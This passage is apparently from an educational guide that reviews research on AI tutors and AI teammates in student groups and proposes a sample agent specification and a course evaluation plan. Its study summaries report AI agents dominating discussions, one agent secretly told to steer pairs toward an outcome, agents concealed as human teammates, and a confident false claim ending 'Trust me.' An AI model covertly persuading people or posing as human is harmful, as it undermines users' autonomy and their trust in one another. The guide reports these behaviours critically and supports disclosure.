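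Students may also be asking fewer questions because the assignments have become clearer, so a teacher should ask them about their contact with classmates and instructors as well. It is better to ask which classmate they could turn to for help tonight than whether AI makes them feel distant. Students should answer before the tutor arrives and again a few weeks later, ideally alongside a similar class that has no tutor. Without the first survey, the teacher can't tell who was already lonely.

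One of Kanchi's instructors watched for students who had regularly come to lectures or office hours and then stopped, and checked in with them immediately. An instructor with several hundred students could ask teaching assistants to do the same for their own groups.

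## Deciding whether to put an AI in a student group

An AI tutor weakens contact between classmates indirectly, when students ask it questions they would have asked each other. An AI teammate affects that contact directly because it joins their conversation. A teacher who adds one to a group hopes to improve the conversation, but the AI may crowd out what the students would have said themselves.

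### The case for an AI teammate

*Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on why group work often disappoints. Small groups get stuck, drift off the task, or let one dominant student decide. The teacher can only visit each table briefly, so groups spend most of the lesson unsupervised. Students then make little use of what their classmates know and leave out steps of their reasoning.

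Lyu and colleagues give an example of the kind of problem they set for middle-school pupils. You start with a row of 1,001 pennies on a table and replace every second coin with a nickel. Then you go back to the start and replace every third coin with a dime, and finally do the same with every fourth coin and a quarter. How much money is on the table? Suppose Felix says there are 333 dimes, because 1,001 divided by 3 is a little over 333, and Dana agrees. Ruth, who is new to the group, has noticed that the last round changes every twelfth coin from a dime to a quarter, which removes 83 dimes and leaves 250, but she says nothing.

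An AI teammate could ask Ruth what she thinks, as a teacher at the table might, and it could do this at every table at once. Nixon and colleagues suggest that such an agent might draw in an overlooked member or slow down a hasty agreement, perhaps more fairly than the group would by itself. They cite research suggesting that groups seldom correct themselves because members quickly form expectations about who has status. These expectations determine who speaks and whose ideas count, which reinforces the expectations. Dana might hesitate to contradict Felix because she has to sit next to him tomorrow, but an AI would not have that reason to hesitate.

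Older software for group work followed fixed scripts and, like the early tutoring systems, was hard to use beyond its prepared tasks. But an agent that runs on a language model can respond to what the group has said. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) also cites two 2025 studies as evidence that AI teammates can improve learning and team performance.

But this argument depends on the AI teammate behaving well. An agent can also repeat itself, or solve the problem before Ruth has decided to speak.

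### Two students and an AI, or three students

In July 2026, Nia Nixon's team at the University of California, Irvine, published *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, an experiment on how an AI changes communication between its human teammates. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the experiment and reports the main figures. Students had about 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers up a mountain for a stranded climber while a storm was building. Midway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings and not registered a route.

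Seventeen teams had three students. Another 16 had two students and an AI called Clever Lamarr, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and had instructions to act as a peer instead of an eager assistant. Full teams would have needed 83 students, but the experiment had 80, so a few teams may have been a member short.

The researchers analysed the chats with Group Communication Analysis (GCA), in which software compares the meaning of each message with that of the messages around it. GCA gives each member six scores. One is participation, which measures how much the member contributes, whatever the content. The other five are easier to explain using the coin problem.

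Suppose Ruth does speak up and writes that some of Felix's dimes later become quarters. Because her message builds on his, it raises her responsivity, the extent to which she takes up what others write. Her social impact, the extent to which others take up what she writes, rises if Felix replies by recalculating but not if he moves on to counting the nickels. Her remark also scores high on newness because nobody had said it before. Internal cohesion is how closely a member's messages resemble their own earlier ones, so someone who keeps making the same point scores high. Communication density is how much information a member conveys in few words. None of the scores shows whether a reply was correct, and they may miss a friendly "nice one" that makes a classmate feel welcome.

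Clever Lamarr contributed the most in all 16 of its teams, and in 14 it ranked first or joint first for internal cohesion. Its messages contained less new information than the students' and conveyed less for their length. The students did not ignore it, though, and its responsivity and social impact did not differ significantly from theirs.

The two students were less responsive than students in all-human teams. Their responsivity averaged 0.065, against 0.098, and their social impact 0.068, against 0.099, both about a third lower. Their messages were just as new and dense as those of other students, but teammates responded to them less.

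After the session, students in the AI teams rated their belonging at 4.58 on average, compared with 5.27 in the all-human teams. This difference is borderline significant after correction for the number of tests. The AI teams also scored lower on status, the sense that members share voice and influence equally, and that result is clearer. Within the AI teams, the more of the conversation the AI took up, the less valued the students felt (r = −0.52).

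Each student in the AI teams also participated less, but this adds little to the finding that the AI talked most. GCA measures participation against an equal share and counts the AI as a member, so once the AI takes more than a third of a three-way conversation, the two students must average less than a third each. SmarterArticles calls the drop striking because the students had one fewer classmate to compete with, but they were also competing with the AI.

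The researchers also checked whether the gap between AI teams and human teams grew during the session. They found no increase, so they concluded that the social disadvantage was there from the start. But with only 33 teams, they could easily have missed a modest change.

### How the design limits the conclusion

In *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, Graffius (2026) accepts the results for the conditions the researchers tested but argues that the original paper claims too much. He is a project-management consultant with his own framework for teams with AI to promote, but most of his objections follow from the study's design.

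The AI teams had two students and the human teams had three, so the experiment combines the effect of adding an AI with the effect of removing a student. This is the right comparison for a teacher choosing between an AI and another student for the third place in a group. It is much less useful for deciding whether to add an AI to three students who already work together. Including pairs without an AI and trios with one would have separated the two effects.

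The teams were also new and met once, for 18 minutes, in a text chat. The result may not hold for a group that lasts a term, since some responses to Alex Ivy, the AI teammate in the five-week study, changed over the weeks. The result applies more directly to a short class discussion among students who hardly know each other. Speech could change the result in either direction, because students in a room can look at each other and talk over an AI, but a loud voice from a speaker may be harder to ignore than text.

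Graffius also points out that Clever Lamarr was a single small model with one fixed persona, limited to very short messages. A better model might well contribute more new information, but it would not necessarily talk less, because how often an agent speaks depends largely on the rules its designers give it. Persona matters too. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), an experiment with 905 people, found that a contrarian AI lowered psychological safety while a supportive one improved discussion.

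The researchers observed how much the AI dominated each conversation but did not vary it. When a pair had little to say, the AI may have filled the silence, and the students may have felt less valued because their human partner hardly wrote. The correlation also comes from only 16 teams, so its true value could be anywhere from about −0.81 to −0.03. The correlation is a reason to test quieter agents, but it does not show that students would feel more valued if the AI talked less.

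The AI teams included only three men, so some of the checks covered only women. The experiment also lacked a strong measure of the quality of the teams' decisions, so a teacher cannot weigh the social drawbacks against any improvement in the work.

### An AI that led the thinking

Choi and colleagues had earlier run a similar comparison with a larger AI model and more students. They put 179 undergraduates in 37 all-human teams and 37 teams with an AI as the third member. Each team had 20 minutes to rank 15 salvaged items by their value for surviving a hypothetical crash landing on the moon or plane crash somewhere remote and cold. The AI ran on GPT-4, with instructions to be empathetic and friendly and to match its teammates' tone.

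| GCA score (average) | AI teammate | Students with the AI | Students in all-human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation (0 = equal share) | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Internal cohesion | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Responsivity | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.080 |
| Social impact | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Newness | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Communication density | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The AI sent an average of 23 messages and each student about 17, so it wrote about 40 percent of the messages. Its messages were also nearly three times as long as the students', although its prompt asked for short ones, so it wrote about two-thirds of the words. A teacher who counted only messages would have underestimated its share of the conversation.

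The AI often acted as the leader. It proposed ways to sort the items, set priorities, and repeatedly asked the students whether they agreed, while students in many teams gave short replies of approval. It said "we" more than twice as often as the students did. But it paid little attention to the mood of the conversation. For example, when one team finished its ranking and a student typed "fire", meaning excellent, the AI replied that fire cannot burn on the moon without oxygen, which was why the matches were ranked 14th.

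Choi and colleagues call this behaviour "socially detached", a label from earlier GCA research for members who talk a lot without working much with others. Once students realized which teammate was the AI, they began to treat it as a secretary, asking it to go over the list, put the items in order, or remind them what was left. Some also asked it to confirm their judgements, and Choi and colleagues conclude that students reasoned less and deferred more to the AI.

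Students in the AI teams also used more social language than students in all-human teams. The researchers suggest that these students handled the social side of the work while the AI did the thinking. But the program the researchers used counts words by category, and a request such as "please provide the list" contains the kind of words it counts as polite. Some of the extra social language may therefore have been instructions to the AI rather than warmth between students.

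In both experiments, the AI contributed the most and added the least new information, but the results for students differed. In the mountain-rescue experiment, students took up each other's ideas about a third less when their group included an AI. In Choi's experiment, students' responsivity and social impact were slightly higher with the AI, though chance could explain the difference. Both experiments replaced a third student with an AI, so the missing student alone is unlikely to explain the drop in the mountain-rescue experiment.

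The task is a more plausible reason for the difference. Two students ranking 15 items have something to compare even when an AI leads the discussion, while discussing a moral question depends more on whether they respond to each other. The AI's role might matter too, because students who use an AI as a secretary can keep talking to each other, whereas Clever Lamarr was instructed to behave like a person. There is no evidence yet for either explanation. The same research group ran both experiments on text-chat platforms, so independent evidence would help. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) reports two randomized experiments in which the presence of an AI changed how people related to each other, including their social cohesion.

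*Coordinating Minds*, a summary of a randomized trial with undergraduates, describes another drawback of AI teammates. Students in human-only teams reported learning more from each other and considering everyone's ideas more fully, while teams with an AI agreed more on their final solutions. The summary presents this as a trade-off between inclusion and efficiency. But easy agreement is one of the faults that an AI teammate is supposed to correct, and Choi's AI kept asking for it. If Felix, Dana and an AI all accept 333 dimes, Ruth has to disagree with three teammates instead of two.

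Helping quieter members is also difficult. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested an AI that supported junior members who disagreed with the rest of their group. Some of them felt supported, but they sent no more messages than before. Their contributions were longer, though the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

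### What middle-school pupils wanted

Lyu and colleagues held a five-day summer camp at an American university in August 2025 for 24 pupils about to enter grades 6 to 8. On two of the days, the pupils first solved mathematics problems in human groups of three or four and then worked with two AI peers, Alice and Bob, which ran on GPT-4o. Each pupil worked alone with the AI peers on the first of these days, and two or three pupils shared them at one computer on the second. The researchers made Alice weaker at mathematics than Bob and had both reason and make mistakes like middle-school pupils.

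| Pupils' ratings (average) | With AI peers | Human group only | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social cohesion | 5.21 | 6.50 | 0.029 |
| Coordination on the task | 4.76 | 5.54 | 0.047 |
| Time pressure (0–20) | 5.67 | 9.62 | 0.002 |
| Physical effort (0–20) | 8.48 | 4.90 | 0.014 |

Pupils felt less rushed with the AI peers but found that the sessions took more effort to operate, because they had to type, move around the screen and make sense of long messages. They also felt less close to the group and less coordinated with it.

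The p-values make these comparisons look stronger than they are. The two questionnaires have ten scales between them, and if the researchers tested all ten, only the result for time pressure would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The human session always came first, so pupils may have been tired or bored by the second. The figures may also include the day each pupil worked alone with the AI, with no classmates to feel close to. The lower cohesion fits the mountain-rescue result, but the study's design could explain part of it.

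The pupils' explanations are more useful for deciding what kind of AI to put in a group. They judged Alice and Bob by the manners they expect of classmates. When an AI peer repeated a suggestion in new words without responding to what they had written, they called it rude or mean. When it went quiet after talking a lot, they assumed it was stuck. Several felt that the AI did the work for them, and one said, "we wanted to figure it out together."

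An AI peer made weaker on purpose is meant to give pupils someone to teach, but these pupils did not welcome the role. "We have to coach the AI," one complained. Another described getting angry at themselves, not at the AI, when its explanation did not help. Teachers may therefore not hear about a bad AI peer if pupils blame themselves for its failures.

On the last day, 16 pupils gave valid answers to a survey about AI features. Twelve said one of their five favourite features was an AI that spots their errors and suggests a double-check. Ten disliked an AI that gives the full answer right away, and five said they would refuse to use one that did. Pupils wanted control over the help, and seven listed choosing the type of help as a favourite. But 12 of the 16 disliked an AI that appears only when asked. One pupil wanted it to stay so that they didn't have to call it back.

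Lyu and colleagues conclude that pupils want an AI that is competent at mathematics but defers to them on pace, strategy and when to reveal an answer. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) found a similar preference among 287 adults, who liked AI partners that complemented their actions and deferred to them.

Some of the pupils' wishes conflict with the evidence that learners tend to accept fluent mistakes. Ten disliked an AI that sometimes admits it isn't sure, and seven liked one that sounds like a confident expert. A teacher should not give them an AI that always sounds confident. One that states specific doubts would be safer.

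Much of what the pupils asked for sounds like a tutor that sits with the group. An AI can give hints, check for errors and set follow-up problems without posing as a classmate. Harris-Watson, whose research on psychological acceptance appears in the introduction, says in Purdue University's *Teammate or tool* (2026) that research has not yet shown any benefit from calling AI a teammate and trying to integrate it as a full one.

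### An AI with a vote

An AI teammate can overrule students if it helps make decisions as well as discuss them. Psychology Today's *When AI Overrules You* (2025) describes an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which 175 engineering undergraduates each designed a bridge structure with two AI teammates, Alex and Taylor. In each of 30 rounds, all three proposed a change and the team chose one by majority vote, then saw whether it had made the bridge better or worse. The researchers varied how good the AI teammates were and whether they agreed with the student or outvoted them.

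Hu and colleagues found that students did not show strong negative emotions when their AI teammates outvoted them, and that changes in students' self-confidence did not match whether the team's choice was better or worse than their own. A student could thus become less sure of a good idea, or more sure of a bad one, and show little sign of being upset, so a teacher who waits for complaints is unlikely to notice.

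Each team had only one human, so the experiment cannot show how it feels when an AI sides with one classmate against another. In a team of two students and an AI, the kind Nixon and Choi studied, giving each member a vote on a choice between two options means the AI decides every question on which the students disagree. These are the questions on which they would learn most from having to persuade each other. An AI in a student group should therefore have no vote, and the students should write the final answer themselves.

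### When to leave a group human

A teacher should not give an AI a place in a group that another student could fill. The mountain-rescue experiment made exactly this swap, and in Choi's experiment the AI that replaced a student dominated the work. If a class doesn't divide evenly into groups, a pair or a group of four is safer than two students and an AI.

New groups are also better off without an AI, especially in the first weeks of a course, when students are still finding out whom they can talk to. The students in the mountain-rescue teams had just met, and their lower sense of belonging appeared within a single session. An AI meant to help a group over a term can join once the students have worked together without it. The same caution applies to discussions of ten or twenty minutes, which leave little time for an AI's help to make up for the share of the conversation it takes up.

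The kind of task matters as much as the age of the group. If students are supposed to learn to divide up work, keep track of decisions or end a discussion, an AI that does these things for them takes away their practice. On questions of judgement, such as the rescue, an AI that gives reasons can sway people, so students should reach their own positions before they see its view. An AI is less of a problem when the task has a checkable answer, because students can test its answers.

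Groups with common problems may need only a simple teaching method. Felix, Dana and Ruth could each write down the number of dimes before anyone speaks. The group would then see that Ruth had 250 and the other two had 333, and would have to explain the difference. For the same purpose, teachers have long assigned roles and set tasks that need every member. These methods cost almost nothing, and none of the experiments here compared them with an AI teammate, so a teacher should try them first.

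An AI teammate is most justified in a group that will work together for weeks, keeps getting stuck on problems with checkable answers, and seldom sees the teacher. Even then, the students should be able to silence it, and the teacher should be able to say what it is meant to fix. Students who would otherwise have no group, such as those in an online course that everyone takes at a different time, also have less to lose, because the AI doesn't replace any classmates. It offers them practice in explaining and arguing, but not company.

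## Setting an AI teammate's role, talking time and disclosure

A teacher who has found a group that could use an AI teammate still has to write the agent's instructions, which determine its role, how much it speaks, what prompts it to speak, and whether students know it is an AI. These choices matter because even with the same model and timing rules, one agent can improve a group's discussion while another makes its members feel less safe speaking up.

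### Questioning the group or drawing people in

Nixon and colleagues randomly assigned nine teams in an education course to a version of Alex Ivy that questioned quick agreement and eight to a supportive version that drew in quiet members. The questioning version could not lecture or supply a final answer. The supportive version could not propose solutions or judge anyone's ideas, so it could have invited Ruth to speak about the coins but could not have told her that 250 dimes was right.

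After each weekly session, students rated how helpful the agent had been and answered three questions about their team's collaboration: whether members combined different ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Students rated the supportive agent less helpful in every session, by 1.57 SD overall (95 percent confidence interval 0.48 to 2.66). In spoken reflections, some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". But the teams that worked with it started with lower collaboration scores than the other teams and ended with higher ones. The difference between the two trends was large (1.30 SD, interval 0.25 to 2.35), and students' use of positive emotion words in their reflections followed the same pattern.

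A teacher who judged the agents after one week, or by how useful students found them, would have dropped the supportive one. Whether that would have been a mistake depends on why its teams improved. The agent may have gradually helped them include everyone, but Nixon and colleagues also suggest that the teams bonded over having to put up with it. Teams that rated their agent less helpful did tend to improve more on collaboration (r = 0.64), though with only 17 teams, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.86. The correlation may also only reflect the difference between the two roles, because the supportive teams both disliked their agent more and improved more.

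The improvement is also uncertain. The analysis uses only sessions 1, 2, 4 and 5, because a technical fault affected the third and the sixth used a much longer task. The researchers rebuilt the agent after the first session, partly because it seemed to contribute little. They changed both versions at once, but the rebuild may have helped one more than the other, and the supportive teams' low starting point comes from the old version. Answers to the three collaboration questions were only moderately consistent (a reliability of 0.64, when researchers usually want at least 0.70). The researchers also tested the pattern on the same data that suggested it. Every team had an AI, so the study cannot show whether either version was better than having no AI.

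Students rated the agent as more helpful in sessions when it wrote more, while their trust in AI before the course did not predict their ratings. A developer who adjusts an agent until students find it helpful is therefore likely to end up with one that talks more. But in the mountain-rescue experiment, students felt less valued when the AI took up more of the conversation.

### When a challenge becomes opposition

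In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) tested a harsher kind of challenge. They put 905 adults, recruited online, in groups of three for ten-minute text chats. Groups ranked items for surviving a plane crash in the cold, discussed whom a self-driving car should protect, or invented a film plot. Some groups were all human, and others included one or two AI agents. A supportive agent encouraged people and looked for agreement, while a contrarian one disagreed and questioned what others wrote. The researchers did not mention AI to participants until the end.

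People in groups of two humans and a contrarian AI reported psychological safety 0.67 SD lower than people in groups of three humans, enough to move an average person to about the 25th percentile. Trained raters, who did not know which groups included an AI, also scored the discussions in the contrarian-AI groups 0.86 SD lower. Groups with a supportive AI scored 0.59 SD higher on discussion quality than all-human groups, and their psychological safety did not differ significantly (+0.15 SD). In the film-plot task, the median score on the safety questionnaire was 35 out of 49 with one contrarian AI and about 40 with a supportive one.

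These effects are large for ten minutes of chat but should be read with caution. The raters scored whole transcripts, so a supportive agent could have raised the quality score through its own good messages. The statistical model also let the effects differ between tasks, so the headline figures may describe only one of the three.

The contrarian agent did help in one way. On the survival task, which has an expert answer, people who worked with it improved their own rankings by 0.85 SD more than people from all-human groups. A teacher might accept some discomfort for that gain, but participants repeated the same ranking task straight afterwards, so the result does not show that they became better at solving other problems.

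Rewording the disagreement may not remove the discomfort. Yan and colleagues tested whether the agents' wording explained their effects. A lack of positive words accounted for part of the drop in discussion quality, but wording explained little of the drop in safety. People may have reacted to the constant opposition itself, or to its timing. The analysis cannot settle the cause, because the researchers did not vary wording separately from stance.

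The same research group also ran experiments with university students recruited through an online site, so these were not classes either. In *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration* (2025), Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues had 224 students invent film plots. With a contrarian AI, 38 percent of groups went at some point from an idea to a challenge and then to a combined proposal, compared with 13 percent of all-human groups. Teachers often hope disagreement will lead to this. But the students' own plots did not become more creative, and the students felt less safe and less satisfied with their teamwork.

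The other experiment, reported in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025), gave 217 students the self-driving car dilemma. In groups with a supportive AI, students gave a reason for, or stated the limits of, 86 percent of their claims, compared with 76 percent in all-human groups and 77 percent in groups with a contrarian AI. The advantage of the supportive AI is only just significant (p = 0.028). The researchers also conclude that the contrarian AI modestly broadened the moral concerns students raised, but the evidence is thin because the main difference was slightly more language about care, which already dominated in every group.

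About a fifth of the students changed their minds about the car after the discussion, and the type of group made no reliable difference. The estimated chance of changing was 30 percent with a contrarian AI and 17 percent without AI, so the study may have been too small to detect a real effect. Discussions with either kind of AI moved less between moral themes. That helps a group that keeps drifting off topic, but in an ethics seminar it could mean students settled too early on one way of seeing the problem.

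Nixon's students found the questioning agent more helpful, while these experiments seem to favour a supportive one, perhaps because the agents challenged people differently. Alex Ivy asked tentative what-if questions when a team agreed too quickly, whereas the contrarian agents opposed people throughout the chat. Nobody has compared these two kinds of challenge directly. Until someone does, the safer choice is an agent that is friendly and asks people about their reasoning without taking the opposite side.

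If a teacher does want the agent to disagree, Jin and colleagues advise limiting it. The agent should challenge rarely, follow each challenge with a prompt to combine the ideas, and acknowledge what the student contributed. They also suggest saving challenges for later in the task, once the group has settled. This advice is reasonable, but they did not test it.

A supportive agent needs limits too, because praise can make a wrong answer seem right. If Felix says there are 333 dimes and the agent replies "Great work!", Ruth has one more reason to keep quiet. The agent can thank Felix for showing his steps without commenting on the result.

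### Turns, words and triggers

The agent, Alex Ivy, was limited to roughly 30 percent of the turns. Most teams had three students, so an equal share for each of the four members would have been 25 percent. On those teams, the agent could take more turns than the average student and stay within its limit.

Limiting an AI teammate's turns also does not limit how many words it writes. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*, studied 212 adults on the survival task, again without telling them about the AI. The study shares its platform and timing rules with the 905-person experiment and may share some participants, so it is not independent confirmation. Each agent checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50 percent chance of posting each time, but could not post more than three messages in a row.

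People wrote about as many messages with an AI as without one (p = 0.263), and the balance between group members did not change significantly (p = 0.684). Students' participation fell in other experiments when an AI joined, but those experiments measured each student's share of the conversation, which can fall even if the student writes as many messages.

The medians show how that share can fall while people write just as much. The AI sent 10 or 11 messages, about 30 percent of the total, and its messages averaged 16 to 18 words, while people's averaged 9 or 10. Each person therefore wrote roughly 100 to 120 words and the AI about 180, more than 40 percent of all the words. The equality score is also hard to interpret. If it leaves out the AI, it compares pairs of people with trios, and two people cannot be as unequal on this scale as three.

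The timing of an agent's messages matters as well as their number. An agent that posts on a timer is as likely to interrupt a group that is working well as one that is stuck. Other systems instead post in response to what is happening in the conversation.

| Agent | What prompts it to speak | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Ivy (Nixon and colleagues) | Quick agreement, or a member who has gone quiet | About 30% of turns |
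| Survival-task agents (*Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*) | A timer and chance | Three messages in a row |
| Lisa (*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*) | Its name, a follow-up question, or a silence of three seconds | Two unprompted turns in a row, a few seconds each |
| Phoenix (*Exploring Teachers' Perspectives on Using Conversational AI Agents for Group Collaboration*) | Its name, or a remark that seems meant for it | About 20 words per reply |

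*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied how prominent a speaking AI agent, Lisa, was in a video call. The study recruited 18 pairs of adults who already knew each other. Each pair had three discussions of 12 to 15 minutes about a fictional school, such as what to put in a school on Mars. In one discussion, Lisa sat at a virtual table with the pair and could speak at any time. In another, it sat outside the circle and could only raise a hand until someone pressed a button to invite it in. In the third, it was absent from the shared call, but each person could visit it in a private room.

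The researchers secretly told Lisa to nudge people towards a particular outcome. When Lisa was in the shared space, pairs cooperated more and examined its suggestions more critically, but they also felt obliged to respond to it, which gave it more chances to influence them. When Lisa was in a private room, each person decided which of its ideas to bring back to their partner. They became more competitive, used Lisa to support their own side, and failed to notice its persuasion because it sounded like agreement.

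This study offers a reason not to give each student a private AI to consult, even if the aim is to protect the group's discussion. Felix could ask his AI whether 333 is right, get a friendly yes, and return to the group more certain than before, without Dana or Ruth seeing the exchange. If the whole group can see the AI's messages, a classmate can at least question them.

Controlling Lisa helped the pairs use it strategically and keep some time to themselves. But the three set-ups changed both Lisa's visibility and the pairs' control over it, so the study cannot separate the two effects. The pairs also discussed questions with no right answer, which may have made Lisa's nudges harder to spot than they would be in mathematics.

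In *Exploring Teachers' Perspectives on Using Conversational AI Agents for Group Collaboration* (2026), Ravi, Stevens and colleagues asked 33 school teachers to try Phoenix, a voice agent meant to act as an equal member of the group. In groups of three around a laptop, the teachers chatted about their favourite fruit, ranked items to save from a sinking ship and then thought of new items to add. Software checked whether each remark was meant for Phoenix before letting it reply.

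Some teachers still complained of interruptions. One said when Phoenix interrupted, the group treated it "like a smoke alarm that needed its batteries changed". Another wanted it to speak only when asked. But groups also forgot about Phoenix for long stretches and then asked its opinion, treating it "like a shy peer", as one teacher put it. Some liked that it raised points without worrying about embarrassing itself.

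One teacher found Phoenix "polite but patronizing" because it answered stupid arguments and well-reasoned ones in the same way. Others used it to check their rankings or break a tie. One of these experienced teachers explained that they let Phoenix decide because the exercise "wasn't that essential". Students may feel the same about a practice task, even though practice is when they most need to argue. An agent that students can ask for help therefore needs an instruction not to settle disagreements.

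The study recorded teachers' opinions after about an hour with an agent that ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. A newer model might follow the conversation better and interrupt less. Better judgment would not solve the problem of ties, because students would have even more reason to let the agent decide.

### Whether students know it is an AI

In the 905-person experiment, people identified only 30.8 percent of their AI teammates as AI. They also labelled 27.6 percent of their human teammates as AI, so their guesses were little better than chance. A school could probably hide an AI in an online student group without most students noticing.

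Researchers have good reason to hide that a teammate is an AI, because people who know this behave differently based on what they expect it can do. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* also argues that concealment lets learners judge an idea on its merits. A teacher could extend this argument to the classroom, since students who recognise an AI may ignore its good questions or, like the students in Choi's experiment, treat it as a secretary.

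The argument for concealing the AI is much weaker in a course. The adults in these experiments had agreed to take part in research, chatted with strangers for ten minutes, and learned about the AI at the end. Yan and colleagues report no complaints. Students in a course have not volunteered for an experiment and usually cannot leave. They may work with the same group for months and confide in someone they take for a classmate, and telling them the truth at the end of term would not undo that.

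Concealing the AI would also harm students' trust in each other. Once students learn that one group contained a hidden AI, they have reason to wonder whether each classmate they know only through chat is human. That suspicion would fall unfairly on real students, perhaps a quiet one with a formal writing style, since people in the experiment mistook more than a quarter of real humans for machines.

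Students also need to know that a teammate is an AI to judge its claims. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*, a sample message from a contrarian agent dismissed a lighter because it had no fluid, although an empty lighter can still make sparks. The message ended "Trust me." A student who knows an AI wrote this can remember that it may be wrong and has no experience of lighting fires, while one who thinks a classmate wrote it may defer out of politeness or assume it comes from personal experience.

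Jin and colleagues hid their own agents but call transparency and informed consent essential in real educational use. If a benefit depends on students not knowing about the AI, a teacher should give up the benefit. A researcher with a strong reason to conceal an agent in a class should go through an ethics review, make participation voluntary and ungraded, and tell students as soon as the session ends.

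Telling students that a teammate is an AI does not make every persona safe, however. Yan and colleagues write that "Disclosure alone is insufficient", because the contrarian agent's effects remained after they accounted for how well people had spotted the AI. But guessing that a teammate is an AI differs from hearing it from the teacher beforehand, and the experiment had no group that was told. People might shrug off a rude remark from a teammate they know is an AI, or they might find it just as discouraging, so a teacher should set a gentle persona as well as disclose the AI.

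Disclosure also limits what a teacher can expect from the personas. Nearly all the evidence for supportive agents comes from people who thought the agent was human. The exception is Nixon's study, where students knew they were rating an AI's helpfulness after each session, and they found the supportive agent annoying. Praise from a program may mean less to students than praise from a classmate, which is another reason to have the agent ask useful questions instead of praising them.

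### A sample specification for a 20-minute discussion

The settings below are for a text chat among three students who have worked together before. The AI joins as a fourth member and doesn't replace a student. The task has an answer that students can check, such as the 1,001-coin problem. Nobody has tested the exact numbers in these settings, so they are a starting point.

| Setting | Rule |
|---|---|
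| Role | Ask for reasons and for other views. Never propose an answer, judge one, break a tie or summarise the decision. |
| Quiet periods | No messages in the first five minutes, while students write down their own answers and begin to talk, or in the last three. |
| Triggers | A student addresses it by name; two students agree on an answer while the third has written nothing about it; or nobody writes for 90 seconds. |
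| Cap | Six messages in total, each of 20 words or fewer, and never two in a row. |
| Disclosure | The label "AI" beside its name on every message, an avatar that does not look like a person, and an explanation from the teacher before the chat opens. |
| Mute | Any student can silence it at any time with one click, without giving a reason. |

The cap is much lower than in the studies. At the pace of the survival-task groups, three students would write about 66 messages and 660 words in 20 minutes. Six 20-word messages from the AI would make up about 8 percent of the messages and 15 percent of the words. A limit on total messages is easier to check than a percentage, which changes as the chat goes on. If students have used all six AI messages by minute 12, the group probably needs the teacher's help.

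In the coin problem, the agent might first speak in the sixth minute, when Dana has agreed with Felix's 333 dimes and Ruth has written nothing. The agent asks, "Did anyone get a different number of dimes?" The question slows down a quick agreement and gives Ruth an opening, so the teacher does not have to choose between Nixon's two roles. It also avoids telling Felix that he is wrong or naming Ruth, who might not enjoy being singled out.

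How the group reached its answer should trigger the agent's questions, whether or not the answer is right. If the agent questioned only mistakes, students would soon learn to treat any question as a sign of an error and change their answer without thinking. Questioning correct answers too makes students defend them. The agent also does not need a solution to the problem, so it has less opportunity to pass on a wrong one.

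If Ruth still says nothing, the agent should drop the question. Repeating it would use up the agent's messages and seem rude, a complaint Lyu's middle-school pupils made about their AI peers. If a student asks the agent directly for the answer, it can suggest checking the twelfth coin by hand. After 90 seconds of silence, it can ask what the group has settled so far. Lisa's three seconds would be far too short, because students may be working something out on paper.

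The teacher's explanation should take less than a minute. It should say that one member of the chat is a computer program that asks questions, that it can be wrong, and that nobody has to answer it. Students should also know who can read the chat afterwards and how to mute the agent. Telling them they may ignore the agent matters because Johnson's pairs felt obliged to respond even to one they knew was artificial.

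For the same reason, the mute button should be anonymous. The chat can show that the AI is muted without showing who muted it, and the AI should not post a goodbye or ask why. One student could use the button to deprive the other two of help, but those two can still ask the teacher. The AI should return only if all three students agree.

Muting the agent should not affect anyone's grade, but the teacher should look at what the agent wrote just before it was muted. If several groups mute it after the same kind of message, that message or its trigger needs changing. If only one group does, its members may have been ready to work without it.

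## Testing a tutor or teammate in a course

The published trials tested other systems, so a school or department has to test whether its own tutor or teammate does harm. Suppose a mathematics department teaches algebra in 12 sections of 30 students and can switch an AI tutor on or off for each section. Before the term starts, it should decide what to measure and which sections will go without the tutor.

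### One measure for each risk

| Risk | Measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning | Closed-book test on new problems of the kind students practised | Two to four weeks after the practice |
| Disengagement | Share of quizzes, assignments and discussions each student completes | Every week |
| Deference | Share of planted errors students accept, alongside the share of right answers they reject | One session near the end |
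| Loss of belonging | Three or four questions on a seven-point scale | Before the tutor arrives and in the last weeks |

All 12 sections should take the same test in class, and whoever marks it should not know which sections had the tutor. Final grades are a weaker measure because if instructors curve every section to a B average, the sections will look equal whatever effect the tutor had.

Students without the tutor can also do the planted-error session if everyone gets the same printed sheet of AI answers. The session should come late, because hunting for mistakes will make students more careful with the tutor afterwards. The department could measure belonging by asking students to rate statements that don't mention AI, such as "I feel that I belong in this class". If the course uses an AI teammate, the department could add a statement about whether it feels safe to disagree with the group.

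One measure for each risk is enough, because every extra measure raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tutor has no effect and a department compares ten unrelated measures at the usual 5 percent threshold, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one difference will look significant. Even with four measures the chance is 19 percent, so the department should name the unaided test as its main measure in advance.

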